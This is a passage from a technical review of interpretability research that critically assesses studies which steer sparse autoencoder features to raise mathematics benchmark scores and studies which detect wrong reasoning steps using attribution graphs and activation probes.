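Shi and colleagues also claim to have found the features that let reinforcement learning improve performance on other subjects. They took questions that the trained model answered correctly and the base model did not, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model across five benchmarks. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected 12.5 to 55.6 percent of its errors, depending on the model and benchmark. But the base model had failed all of these questions, so changing its answers could only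 help. On a question with four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks another at random is right a third of the time, and several of the reported gains are close to that. Amplifying random features to the same strength would show how much of the improvement is specific to the features they chose.

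## Steering features to raise mathematics scores

Raising a model's score on a whole benchmark is harder than correcting questions it has failed, because steering can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Several groups have tried, and most report gains of a few points, such as the 2.2 points that Galichin and colleagues found on MATH500.

### The formula and its open choices

Most trials add one feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

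$$x'_t = x_t + \lambda_t\, s_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, $s_i$ is a reference strength (such as the highest value recorded for that feature), and $\lambda_t$ is a multiplier for token $t$. The researcher chooses the feature, the layer, the multiplier and which tokens to steer. A small multiplier does nothing, and a large one makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense, so most groups search for a value in between.

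The search for the best steering setting has to be counted as part of the experiment. Testing ten features at five strengths and two layers gives 100 versions of a trial, and the best of them will appear to raise scores even if none has a real effect.

### How much of a gain could be noise

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

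| Benchmark and typical score | Questions | One answer is worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 27% | 30 | 3.3 points | 8.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond, 38% | 198 | 0.5 points | 3.4 points |
| MATH500, 80% | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| GSM8K test set, 83% | 1,319 | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

A score of 27 percent on one AIME is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 43 percent.

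A steering trial runs the same questions with and without steering, so only answers that switch between right and wrong affect the change in score. If steering corrects $c$ of $n$ answers and spoils $w$, the score changes by $(c-w)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{c+w}/n$ if steering has no real effect. If 30 of 300 answers switch, the standard error is $\sqrt{30}/300$, or 1.8 percentage points. A single setting with no real effect would usually move the score by less than twice that. But the best of ten such settings would raise it by 2.8 points on average, because the largest of ten independent normal draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

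### Steering with and without a dictionary

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for useful features by writing each solution in two ways. GPT-4.1 produced a verbal version ("First, simplify each term with the same base") and a symbolic version made up of formulas for 100 problems. The researchers averaged each feature's strength over the tokens of each version and ranked features by the typical size of the difference:

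$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \left|\, \bar z_i(\text{verbal}_p) - \bar z_i(\text{symbolic}_p) \,\right|$$

The subtraction removes features for commas and other punctuation, which fire about equally on both versions. But it would also remove a feature that represents the same inference in words and in symbols, as Ma and colleagues' paraphrase criterion requires. The features that remain include one for numeric expressions and one for statements about how variables are related. These remaining features may reflect how a solution looks more than the reasoning in it.

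The researchers then steered one high-ranking feature at a time. They also developed a version that needs no SAE. It takes the difference between the average raw activations of the two versions of each solution, puts these differences into the columns of a matrix $A$, and looks for the unit vector $u$ along which they are largest:

$$\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \; u^\top A A^\top u$$

The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of $AA^\top$, and the researchers steer with one of the top ten. The table gives accuracy in percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

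| Benchmark | Unsteered | SAE feature | Without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (300 questions) | 82.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| MATH500, levels 3 and 4 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| High-school mathematics from MMLU | 73.0 | 76.3 | 78.2 |
| MathOAI | 78.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |

The version without an SAE did as well or better on three of the four benchmarks, so this trial gives little reason to train a dictionary for steering. In two ordinary instruction-following models, steering with the SAE features changed scores by between -0.4 and +2.7 points.

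Li, Wang and colleagues searched for good features and strengths on the same 300 GSM8K questions they used to report results. The three gains on those questions are between 2.3 and 3.0 points, about what the best of ten useless settings would produce in the example above. The 4.8-point gain on MathOAI is harder to dismiss, although the 100 problems used to rank the features came from that collection.

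The unsteered model was also performing well below its ability. It got 78.1 percent on the middle levels of MATH500, while Venhoff and colleagues measured 94.0 percent for the same model on the whole benchmark. Li, Wang and colleagues stopped solutions at 2,500 tokens and applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. A mathematical solution has to repeat its numbers and symbols, so some of the gain from steering may come from offsetting the harm these settings did.

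They report that steering lengthened the reasoning, but they measured this on the quarter of questions to which the unsteered model had given its shortest answers. The model would tend to give longer answers to those questions on almost any second attempt, even without steering, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra length, if any, comes from the feature.

### One feature or one added word

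Some gains from steering are far too large to be noise. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports that steering a single feature more than doubles the GSM8K score of Gemma-2-9B, a base model with no instruction training. Xie compared prompts with and without eight worked examples and chose the feature from those that were among the most active at the end of the prompt only when the examples were present.

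Constant steering made the smaller Gemma-2-2B write "Since Since Since", so Xie reduces the multiplier as the answer gets longer:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 \left(\frac{1}{1 + \omega t}\right)^k$$

With $\lambda_0 = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the multiplier falls from 400 at the first token to 119 at the second, 50 at the third and less than 2 at the eleventh, so this kind of steering mostly determines how the answer begins.

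Xie also tested words that could have a similar effect, by adding each one to the prompt without steering. For comparison, Xie steered with a difference vector, the average difference between raw activations with and without the worked examples. This vector reliably made Gemma-2-2B begin its output with "If" and Gemma-2-9B with "First". The table shows accuracy in percent, judged by the last number in the output. SVAMP is a set of short word problems.

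| Condition | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.8 | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| Written instruction | 11.1 | 42.8 | 60.1 |
| SAE feature | 16.8 | 49.1 | 68.6 |
| Added word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 16.4 | 48.7 | 67.5 |
| Difference vector | 12.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Added word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 15.1 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2 | 69.6 | 80.6 |

On GSM8K, steering with the feature scores half a point higher than prompting with the matching word in both models, a difference of about six questions out of 1,319. Xie concludes that such a prompt may already activate the model's reasoning ability enough. Prompting with eight worked examples scores much higher than either method.

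Xie also reports that SAE features outperform difference vectors in mathematics. That holds for most of the comparisons, but on GSM8K with Gemma-2-9B, the difference vector scores 4 points higher. Tuning also raised the features' scores somewhat, since the reported results for this model use whichever $k$ worked better on each benchmark, $k = 3$ for GSM8K and $k = 4$ for SVAMP.

### Steering towards a chosen strategy

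*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* tries to make a model use a chosen strategy at a particular moment, which a word at the start of an answer can't do. It covers five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method and trying out assumptions. After filtering the features by keyword, the researchers steer with each remaining feature on a small validation set of AIME solutions. A language model then judges whether the next 512 tokens show more of the intended strategy than the unsteered text does.

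On new AIME solutions from two reasoning models, steering with the chosen features succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for difference vectors, 43 percent for instructions inserted into the working, and 41 percent for directly raising the scores of the strategy's keywords. The researchers take the gap between features and keywords as evidence that the features encode something deeper than words.

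The choice of layer makes this doubtful. The main experiments steer at the last layer, after which the model only normalises the vector and converts it into logits. If $U$ is the matrix that makes this conversion, then, leaving the normalisation aside,

$$U^\top(x + \lambda d) = U^\top x + \lambda\, U^\top d$$

Steering at the final layer adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and that amount is the same at every step. No later layer processes the change, so it can affect the rest of the solution only through the tokens the model picks. In effect, this is still keyword boosting, but with a learned weight for every token in the vocabulary instead of a short handwritten list. In Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, features from layers after the twentieth gave similar control, and steering before the final layer lets the remaining layers respond to the edit. An accuracy trial at one of those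 earlier layers would provide more evidence about reasoning.

To test whether the control is useful, the researchers collected wrong solutions, appended "wait" to each and steered the model's continuation. A small trained network, the router, chose among 15 features for each solution. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers corrected.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers | "Wait" alone | Difference vector | SAE feature |
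|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 495 | 21 | 22 | 33 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 163 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | 878 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 141 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 73 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 641 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

The features did best in every row, by an average of 7 points over "wait" alone and 5 over difference vectors. These percentages cover only answers that were already wrong, although the paper's abstract describes the 7 points as an improvement in accuracy. On MATH500, 495 of 4,000 attempts gave wrong answers. Steering corrected about 163 of these and "wait" alone about 104, a difference of 1.5 percent of all attempts.

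The method also requires knowing which answers to steer. If it were applied to all 4,000 attempts, it would gain nothing if it made 5 percent of the 3,505 correct answers wrong. The study doesn't measure how often steering does this.

The comparison with "wait" alone is useful because both methods give the model more time to think. But the steered model also has the router, which the researchers trained on thousands of other problems to pick the features most likely to lead to a correct answer. Some of the advantage may come from choosing a suitable strategy for each problem, which a prompt could also express. Having the router choose among written instructions instead of features could separate the effect of choosing a strategy from the effect of steering.

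The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solve AIME 2024 problems while they subtracted, throughout each solution, a feature for verifying by another method. These checks fell from 13 to 9 per solution, and the average solution length fell from about 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7 to 43.3 percent, or one question in 30. Removing hesitation features from the adapter copy of a similar model also shortened its answers, without lowering accuracy on three easier benchmarks.

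### Features chosen for their effect on the answer

Instead of starting from words or activation strengths, researchers can ask which features make a correct final answer more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, do this with a method they call integrated policy gradient. It borrows from reinforcement learning but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each gets an advantage $A$, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. A component's score is

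$$\text{IPG}_i = \sum_t z_{t,i} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[ A \cdot \frac{\partial \log P(\text{token}_t \mid \beta z_t)}{\partial z_{t,i}} \right] d\beta$$

where $\beta$ scales the components from zero up to their actual strengths $z_t$. Averaging over this path makes the score less dependent on the slope at a single point.

Suppose one correct solution has an advantage of 1 and one wrong solution has an advantage of −1. A feature that adds 0.3 to the log-probability of the correct solution and 0.1 to that of the wrong one gets a score of $(0.3 - 0.1)/2 = 0.1$. A feature for fluent English that adds 0.3 to both log-probabilities gets a score of zero. The method therefore ignores much of what all solutions have in common, and no one has to specify what reasoning looks like.

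The researchers then multiply the strengths of the top-scoring components by a constant, so an inactive feature stays at zero. They apply the method to SAE features and to single entries of the residual stream, which they call neurons. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

| Components amplified | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
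| Random neurons | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Features chosen by ReasonScore | 83.3 | 64.0 | 13.3 | 25.8 |
| Difference vector | 83.9 | 62.6 | 16.7 | 28.8 |
| Neurons chosen by IPG | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Features chosen by IPG | 84.8 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 35.4 |

Steering random neurons raised the AIME score by two questions, as much as many published gains. Steering the features chosen by IPG raised it by only one question more, to 20 percent, and amplifying the most active neurons gave the same score. The published margins of error for AIME, between about 3 and 5 points, are too narrow to account for the uncertainty of a 30-question test.

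The advantage over random neurons, 1.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH500, is more credible. The dictionary contributes very little to it in this model, since neurons chosen in the same way score within 0.2 points of the features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, features did better than neurons on MATH500, at 44.0 percent against 42.4. Li, Zhang and colleagues report the best configuration of every method, which probably inflates all the gains somewhat.

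The large gain on GPQA depends on the reward. The unsteered model scored at the level of guessing among four options. When the researchers rewarded only correct final answers, amplifying the components gave a score of 26.8 percent, the same as amplifying random neurons. They got the higher scores when the reward came from a separate model that rates whole solutions.

Ablation gives clearer results than amplification. Setting the top IPG features to zero cut accuracy on MATH500 from 63.0 to 28.8 percent, while doing the same to random features cut it only to 59.8 percent. On general instructions, ablating the IPG features had no more effect than ablating random ones. So the model needs these features to score well in mathematics, but not necessarily to do the mathematics. One fires on calculations such as "0.25 * 80 = 20", and another on "Therefore, the answer is". Without the second, a model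 might calculate correctly but fail to state its result.

The researchers also checked whether the gain carries over to other problems. Neurons chosen on MATH500 raised the GSM8K score from 82.4 to 84.1 percent. The average answer stayed at about 320 tokens, so longer answers can't explain this gain.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then took the neurons they had found in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and amplified them in a related distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It solved nine problems instead of five on AIME 2024 and nine instead of four on AIME 2025. They infer, unlike Venhoff and colleagues, that distillation preserves the base model's mechanisms. But their unsteered distilled model scored only 60.6 percent on MATH500, where Venhoff and colleagues measured 93.4 percent, so something in the setup was lowering its score, and the amplification may have partly compensated for that.

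### When steering lowers scores

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and colleagues report a small steering trial that produced no gains. They took the three features from layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B that best separated mathematical solutions from ordinary text, and added each at twice its highest recorded strength. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
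|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 30 questions for AIME and 198 for GPQA Diamond. On AIME, the losses are two, five and zero questions. Even if steering feature 0 made five right answers wrong and corrected none, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

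The fall on GPQA from 37.9 to 13.6 percent, about 48 questions, is much larger than noise would explain. Lost reasoning ability alone can't explain it either, because guessing at random among the four options would score about 25 percent. The lower score suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Steering equally hard in a random direction might have the same effect.

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, which fits feature 578 but not the other two. Ma and colleagues warn against judging a feature by its steering results, and their warning applies to losses as well as gains. They tried only one strength, so weaker steering might have helped. Researchers who search over strengths and publish only the best result would have left out the rows where scores collapsed, which could explain much of the contrast with the positive trials.

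### The controls a gain needs

Each of five controls tests a different explanation for a higher score. Steering along random directions shows what any disturbance of the same size does. A plain prompt shows whether a simpler method gives the same gain, and a difference vector shows whether the dictionary was necessary. Comparing answers of equal length rules out a gain that comes only from writing more. Choosing the feature and its strength on separate problems prevents the search from inflating the result. A dash in the table means the study's main comparison lacks that control.

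| Study | Random directions | Plain prompt | Difference vector | Equal length | Separate tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | – | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Xie | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *Controllable LLM Reasoning* | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ma and colleagues | – | – | – | – | One fixed strength |

"Partly" covers several cases. Li, Wang and colleagues compare their SAE-free method with an elaborate prompting method that retrieves example steps, but not with a simple instruction. The "wait" condition in the strategy study also lengthens the solution, though not necessarily by the same amount. Li, Zhang and colleagues use equal lengths and separately chosen components only in their transfer test.

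Random directions also need as much tuning as the features they are compared with. If a researcher tries 50 combinations of feature and strength but only one random direction, the best combination could beat the random direction by luck. A fair test would try the same number of each on one set of problems, then compare the best of each once on another set.

### Whether readable features steer better

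Researchers often choose features to steer by reading their labels, which makes sense only if features that are easy to interpret are also good at changing the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this assumption on 90 SAEs. They trained 30 for each of three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model label features and predict which new texts would activate them. To measure steering, they had another judge rate whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

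The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Across all the SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, so in about 65 percent of pairs the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. $\tau$ was highest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. For those with 520 or more, it was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero.

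Wang, Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the features they had steered were ineffective, so they selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 52.5 percent on average compared with the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering scores and interpretability disappeared, with $\tau$ close to zero.

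This study used general instructions, not mathematical problems, and compared whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether features with better labels steer better within one dictionary. For reasoning strategies, *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* compares selection methods more directly. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 61 percent of the features selected for raising keyword scores could control a strategy, compared with 33 percent of those selected by ReasonScore. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52 and 27 percent.

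## Detecting wrong steps from the internal graph

When researchers steered wrong answers towards better strategies, they already knew which answers were wrong. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows this in advance, so a way to find wrong steps would be useful whether or not steering can repair them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses attribution graphs to look for wrong reasoning steps. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), is based on the idea that faulty computations differ in structure from sound ones, so a classifier could tell them apart without reading the text.

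### From a written step to a score

Zhao and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. They replace the MLP in each of its 32 layers with a transcoder that has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 strongest on each token. For every step the model writes, they build an attribution graph at the step's last token and prune it to the parts that carry most of the influence on the output. They then reduce each graph to a fixed list of statistics, in three families:

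- Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how spread out they are).
- Node statistics include the average and maximum feature strength, the average influence of a node, and the number of active features in each layer.
- Topological statistics include how densely the arrows connect the nodes, how much influence passes through a few hubs, and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

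A gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, uses these statistics to estimate whether the step is wrong. The statistics don't include what each feature means, so the classifier may be unable to distinguish a graph with a strong "multiplication" feature from one with a strong "addition" feature.

The token at which a graph is computed also limits what it can explain. After the model has written "7 * 14 = 98", a graph at the last token shows how the model chooses what to write next, perhaps a line break. The addition graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku end at the "=" sign, where the model computes the answer.

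### The labelled steps

The model evaluated Boolean expressions and arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and solved the GSM8K test problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, labeled each step as correct or incorrect. For the first two tasks, a program supplied a second label. After each step, Zhao and colleagues had the smaller model write out the current expression, and the program checked whether the expression's value had changed. After "3 + 5 = 8", for example, (3 + 5) * 2 should become 8 * 2, and both equal 16. The researchers kept only steps on which the two labels agreed. They also dropped everything after the first wrong step, because a later step may be a correct calculation with a wrong number.

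The filter made the labels cleaner but seems to have removed most of the errors. Judging by its published accuracy, the model got about 9,250 of 40,000 arithmetic expressions wrong, and each wrong answer must contain a first wrong step. The data include only about 1,900 wrong steps, so roughly four fifths are missing. For Boolean expressions, more than 90 percent are missing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter tends to remove ambiguous errors, so they tested the classifier mainly on clear ones.

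GSM8K may have the opposite problem, with correct steps labeled as wrong, because only the judge supplied labels. The model got about 319 of the 1,319 problems wrong, but the judge marked about 577 steps as wrong, at most one per solution. If there was one solution per problem, more than 250 of those steps come from solutions that reached the right answer. A solution can recover from a mistake, but some of these steps were probably correct.

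### How well it detects errors

Zhao and colleagues report three measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50 percent. AUPR averages precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, over all detection rates. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of wrong steps in the data. The third measure is the false positive rate at a 95 percent detection rate, which is the share of correct steps the classifier flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the wrong ones. All figures in the table are percentages.

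| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best baseline | AUPR, CRV | False positive rate, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2 | 75.87 | 58.81 | 0.97 | 79.17 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2 | 92.47 | 76.45 | 28.92 | 37.09 |
| GSM8K | 6.6 | 70.17 | 62.55 | 14.3 | 79.61 |

CRV beat all ten baselines on every measure. The Boolean test set contains only about 50 wrong steps, so AUROC on it has a standard error of around 4 points, but the 17-point gap is too large to be noise. The comparison is uneven, however, because CRV is trained on labelled steps while eight of the ten baselines involve no training. The best baselines use only the model's scores for the next token. A classifier trained on several such confidence measures at once would be a fairer baseline.

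### Why rare errors are hard to flag

Precision depends on how common errors are. If a share $\pi$ of steps is wrong, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of the wrong steps and $f$ of the correct ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Of 10,000 Boolean steps in this dataset, about 20 are wrong. At 95 percent detection, CRV catches 19 of them but also flags about 7,900 of the 9,980 correct steps, so only one in 417 flagged steps is wrong. Picking the same number of steps at random would catch about 16 of the 20.

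For arithmetic, CRV would catch 114 of 120 errors but raise about 3,660 false alarms, so one flag in 33 would be right. For GSM8K, one flag in 13 would be right, only slightly better than the one in 15 expected from flagging steps at random. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. That trade-off looks worthwhile for arithmetic, where the AUPR of 28.92 is far above the 1.2 percent expected from guessing.

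If the Boolean data included all the missing errors, about 3 percent of steps would be wrong and one in 28 of CRV's flags would be correct. This assumes that CRV would detect ambiguous errors as easily as clear ones, which it probably wouldn't.

### What the classifier may have learned

A classifier trained on one task does poorly on the others. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
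|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different structural signatures in different tasks. But the results would look much the same if the classifier had instead learned which kinds of steps tend to be wrong in each dataset, such as late steps or steps in long problems.

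Zhao and colleagues' conference poster compares correct and wrong steps on GSM8K using five statistics. The largest difference, 0.86 standard deviations, is in the total number of active features. Each transcoder allows 128 active features per token, so across 32 layers the total is about 4,096 times the number of tokens in the text so far, which makes it little more than a measure of length. The plotted totals of about 0.5 to 2 million correspond to texts of roughly 120 to 490 tokens.

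Length can help predict errors because long problems are often harder and the first lines of a solution seldom contain a calculation. The judge also had instructions to mark phrases like "Let's solve this step by step" as correct. If a fifth of the correct steps were such phrases, a classifier that recognised only those and guessed on the rest would reach an AUROC of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent.

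Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the step being checked. On GSM8K, AUROC was 70.32 percent, the same as with the finished step, so the classifier may mostly be estimating how likely the next step is to be wrong. On arithmetic, the earlier graph reached 85.95 percent, 6.5 points below the later one, so the finished step adds information there. CRV also kept its lead on arithmetic expressions at each length tested (5, 7 and 10 operators), which makes problem length a less likely explanation for that lead.

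The researchers then removed one family of statistics at a time, again on arithmetic.

| Statistics removed | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47 | 37.09 |
| Global | 89.62 | 44.54 |
| Node | 88.31 | 49.07 |
| Topological | 90.89 | 39.19 |

The model's confidence in its next token belongs to the global family. Without that family, AUROC is still 13 points above the best baseline, so confidence can't explain most of the arithmetic result. The graph's topology contributes the least. Node statistics contribute more, but only some of them, the influence scores, require a graph. The others, feature strengths and counts per layer, require only transcoders. Zhao and colleagues did not test the strengths and counts alone, so it is unclear how much the graph adds.

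### Repairing a calculation

In one case, Zhao and colleagues corrected an error that CRV had detected. The model was evaluating 7*((5+9)+7), which equals 147. It wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then 7 * 14 = 98, multiplying before it had finished the brackets, and arrived at 105. CRV flagged the second step. The researchers traced the flag to the unusually strong activation of a last-layer feature that they associate with multiplication. When they reran the model with this feature set to zero at that point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 * 21 = 147.

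The opposite intervention corrected a second error. For −(5+(4*9)), the model had written −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

The first case shows that the feature affected the choice of operation on this prompt, and that the model could finish the problem once it chose correctly. But an edit in the last layer, like the final-layer strategy steering, acts directly on the next token's scores, so lowering the score of "Multiply" might have worked just as well.

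The feature isn't a fault in itself either. In (7*(5+9))+7, multiplying 7 by 14 is the right second step, and the same edit could produce an error there. Zhao and colleagues call the repair a proof of concept, but they also say the two cases show that CRV's signatures are causally involved in errors. Two hand-picked successes are weak evidence for that, since nobody knows how many attempts would fail. A stronger test would apply one fixed rule to every flagged step and to a sample of correct steps, then count how many answers it corrects and how many it makes wrong.

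### Simple probes as rivals

Two of the baselines, probes trained on raw activations, had AUROCs between 53 and 56 percent on all three tasks, which is close to guessing. If raw activations really contained so little information about errors, a method like CRV would be necessary.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, got much better results with probes. They had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and trained probes on the residual stream at the "=" sign to predict whether the first digit of the answer would be right. Most of their detectors were over 90 percent accurate, and some approached 95 percent. One design uses one probe to predict the digit the model is about to write and another to predict the correct digit, and reports an error when the two digits differ.

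The detectors trained on bare sums were also about 85 percent accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model wrote its working in free form, the best detector was 72 percent accurate.

| | Zhao and colleagues' probes | Sun and colleagues' probes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation used | Average over the whole step | At the "=" sign |
| Errors to detect | Any error in a step | Wrong first digit of a sum |
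| Share of wrong examples | 0.2 to 6.6% | About half |
| Best layers | 0 for two tasks, 9 or 12 for arithmetic | The last few |
| Result | AUROC of 53 to 56% | Accuracy of 72 to 95% |

The choice of layer 0 probably means that the search failed to train a good probe. Layer 0 contains the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP block has acted, so a probe there can only recognise which words the step contains. A training failure would not be surprising with 4,096 inputs and only around 200 wrong Boolean steps to learn from.

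Averaging may also hide an error that shows up on a single token. Zhao and colleagues found that a probe on the last token did slightly worse than averaging, but they don't report results for a probe on the token where the model computes a result. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares five ways of combining a step's activations and chooses an exponential weighting over time.

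However, Sun and colleagues gave their probes an easier task. In the repaired example, "7 * 14 = 98" is correct arithmetic, so a probe that detects calculation errors at the "=" sign shouldn't flag it. CRV may detect planning mistakes that such a probe can't. Probes also do worse on harder sums. On Wen and colleagues' ten-digit additions, one probe identified the correct digit 94.85 percent of the time on balanced data, but another correctly classified the model's own digit as right or wrong only 82.41 percent of the time.

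Probes also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Gemma 2 2B gets only about 1 percent of three-digit sums wrong. Over 10,000 sums, a probe that correctly classified 95 percent of right answers and 95 percent of wrong ones would catch 99 of 104 errors and raise about 495 false alarms. About one flag in six would mark a real error, which is still far better than CRV's one in 33 on a different arithmetic task.

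For a direct comparison, researchers would train probes on the steps Zhao and colleagues used, with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, at the tokens where the model chooses an operation or computes a result. Zhao and colleagues have released their data, so others could run this comparison.

### Detecting an error and fixing it

Sun and colleagues tried to use their detector to correct wrong steps. It flagged 200 steps in word problems, and 178 of them were wrong. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 11.8 percent of the wrong ones, or about 21, and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. Wen and colleagues found that the same approach corrected 0.08 percent of errors on ten-digit sums.

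Probes can also predict whether a whole solution will be wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on solutions to only 100 MATH500 problems. On new problems, it reached an AUROC of about 95 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and 81 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. They interpret this as hidden awareness of errors, but the probe may mostly be recognising hard problems.

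To control for difficulty, they compared correct and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts still scored higher, by 0.55 standard deviations for the Qwen model and 0.69 for the Llama model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of only about 65 and 69 percent. The score therefore carries some information about the individual attempt, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

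This may explain why the probe was a poor guide for choosing among attempts. Picking the solution with the best probe score out of 12 gave 62 percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 75 percent for a majority vote. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations changed accuracy by −6 to +4 points across two models. Mixing the 3B model's activations equally with those from a correct solution lowered its accuracy to zero, apparently because the text became incoherent. Researchers can therefore find information about errors in a model's activations without being able to use it to correct them.

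### Sparse features as classifier inputs

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. To test whether adding SAE features to five standard methods helped, they chose the method that did best on validation data for each task and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose SAE features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

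On average, sparse features did not help when examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong. They might be expected to help more in the first two cases, which also arise with wrong steps. They also often did worse when the test text differed from the training text. For example, a feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 99 percent on English sentences and 64 percent on French ones.

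One comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues resembles the CRV study. They combined SAE features from all of a prompt's tokens and compared them with probes on the last token's raw activation. The SAE features did better on 19.6 percent of the datasets. When the raw-activation probes could also draw on all tokens, that figure fell to 8.7 percent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

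This does not rule out CRV, because attribution graphs also describe connections between features, and the 113 tasks do not include finding wrong steps in a solution. But it is a good reason to doubt near-chance probe results until someone has tried harder to train the probes.

### Cost and later work

For CRV, Zhao and colleagues trained transcoders on 32 Nvidia H200 processors and had to build a separate graph for each of nearly 300,000 steps. They say it takes orders of magnitude more compute than the other methods, and they present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical verifier. Sun and colleagues ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card, and their longest probe training run took an hour. A trained probe needs only activations that the model already computes.

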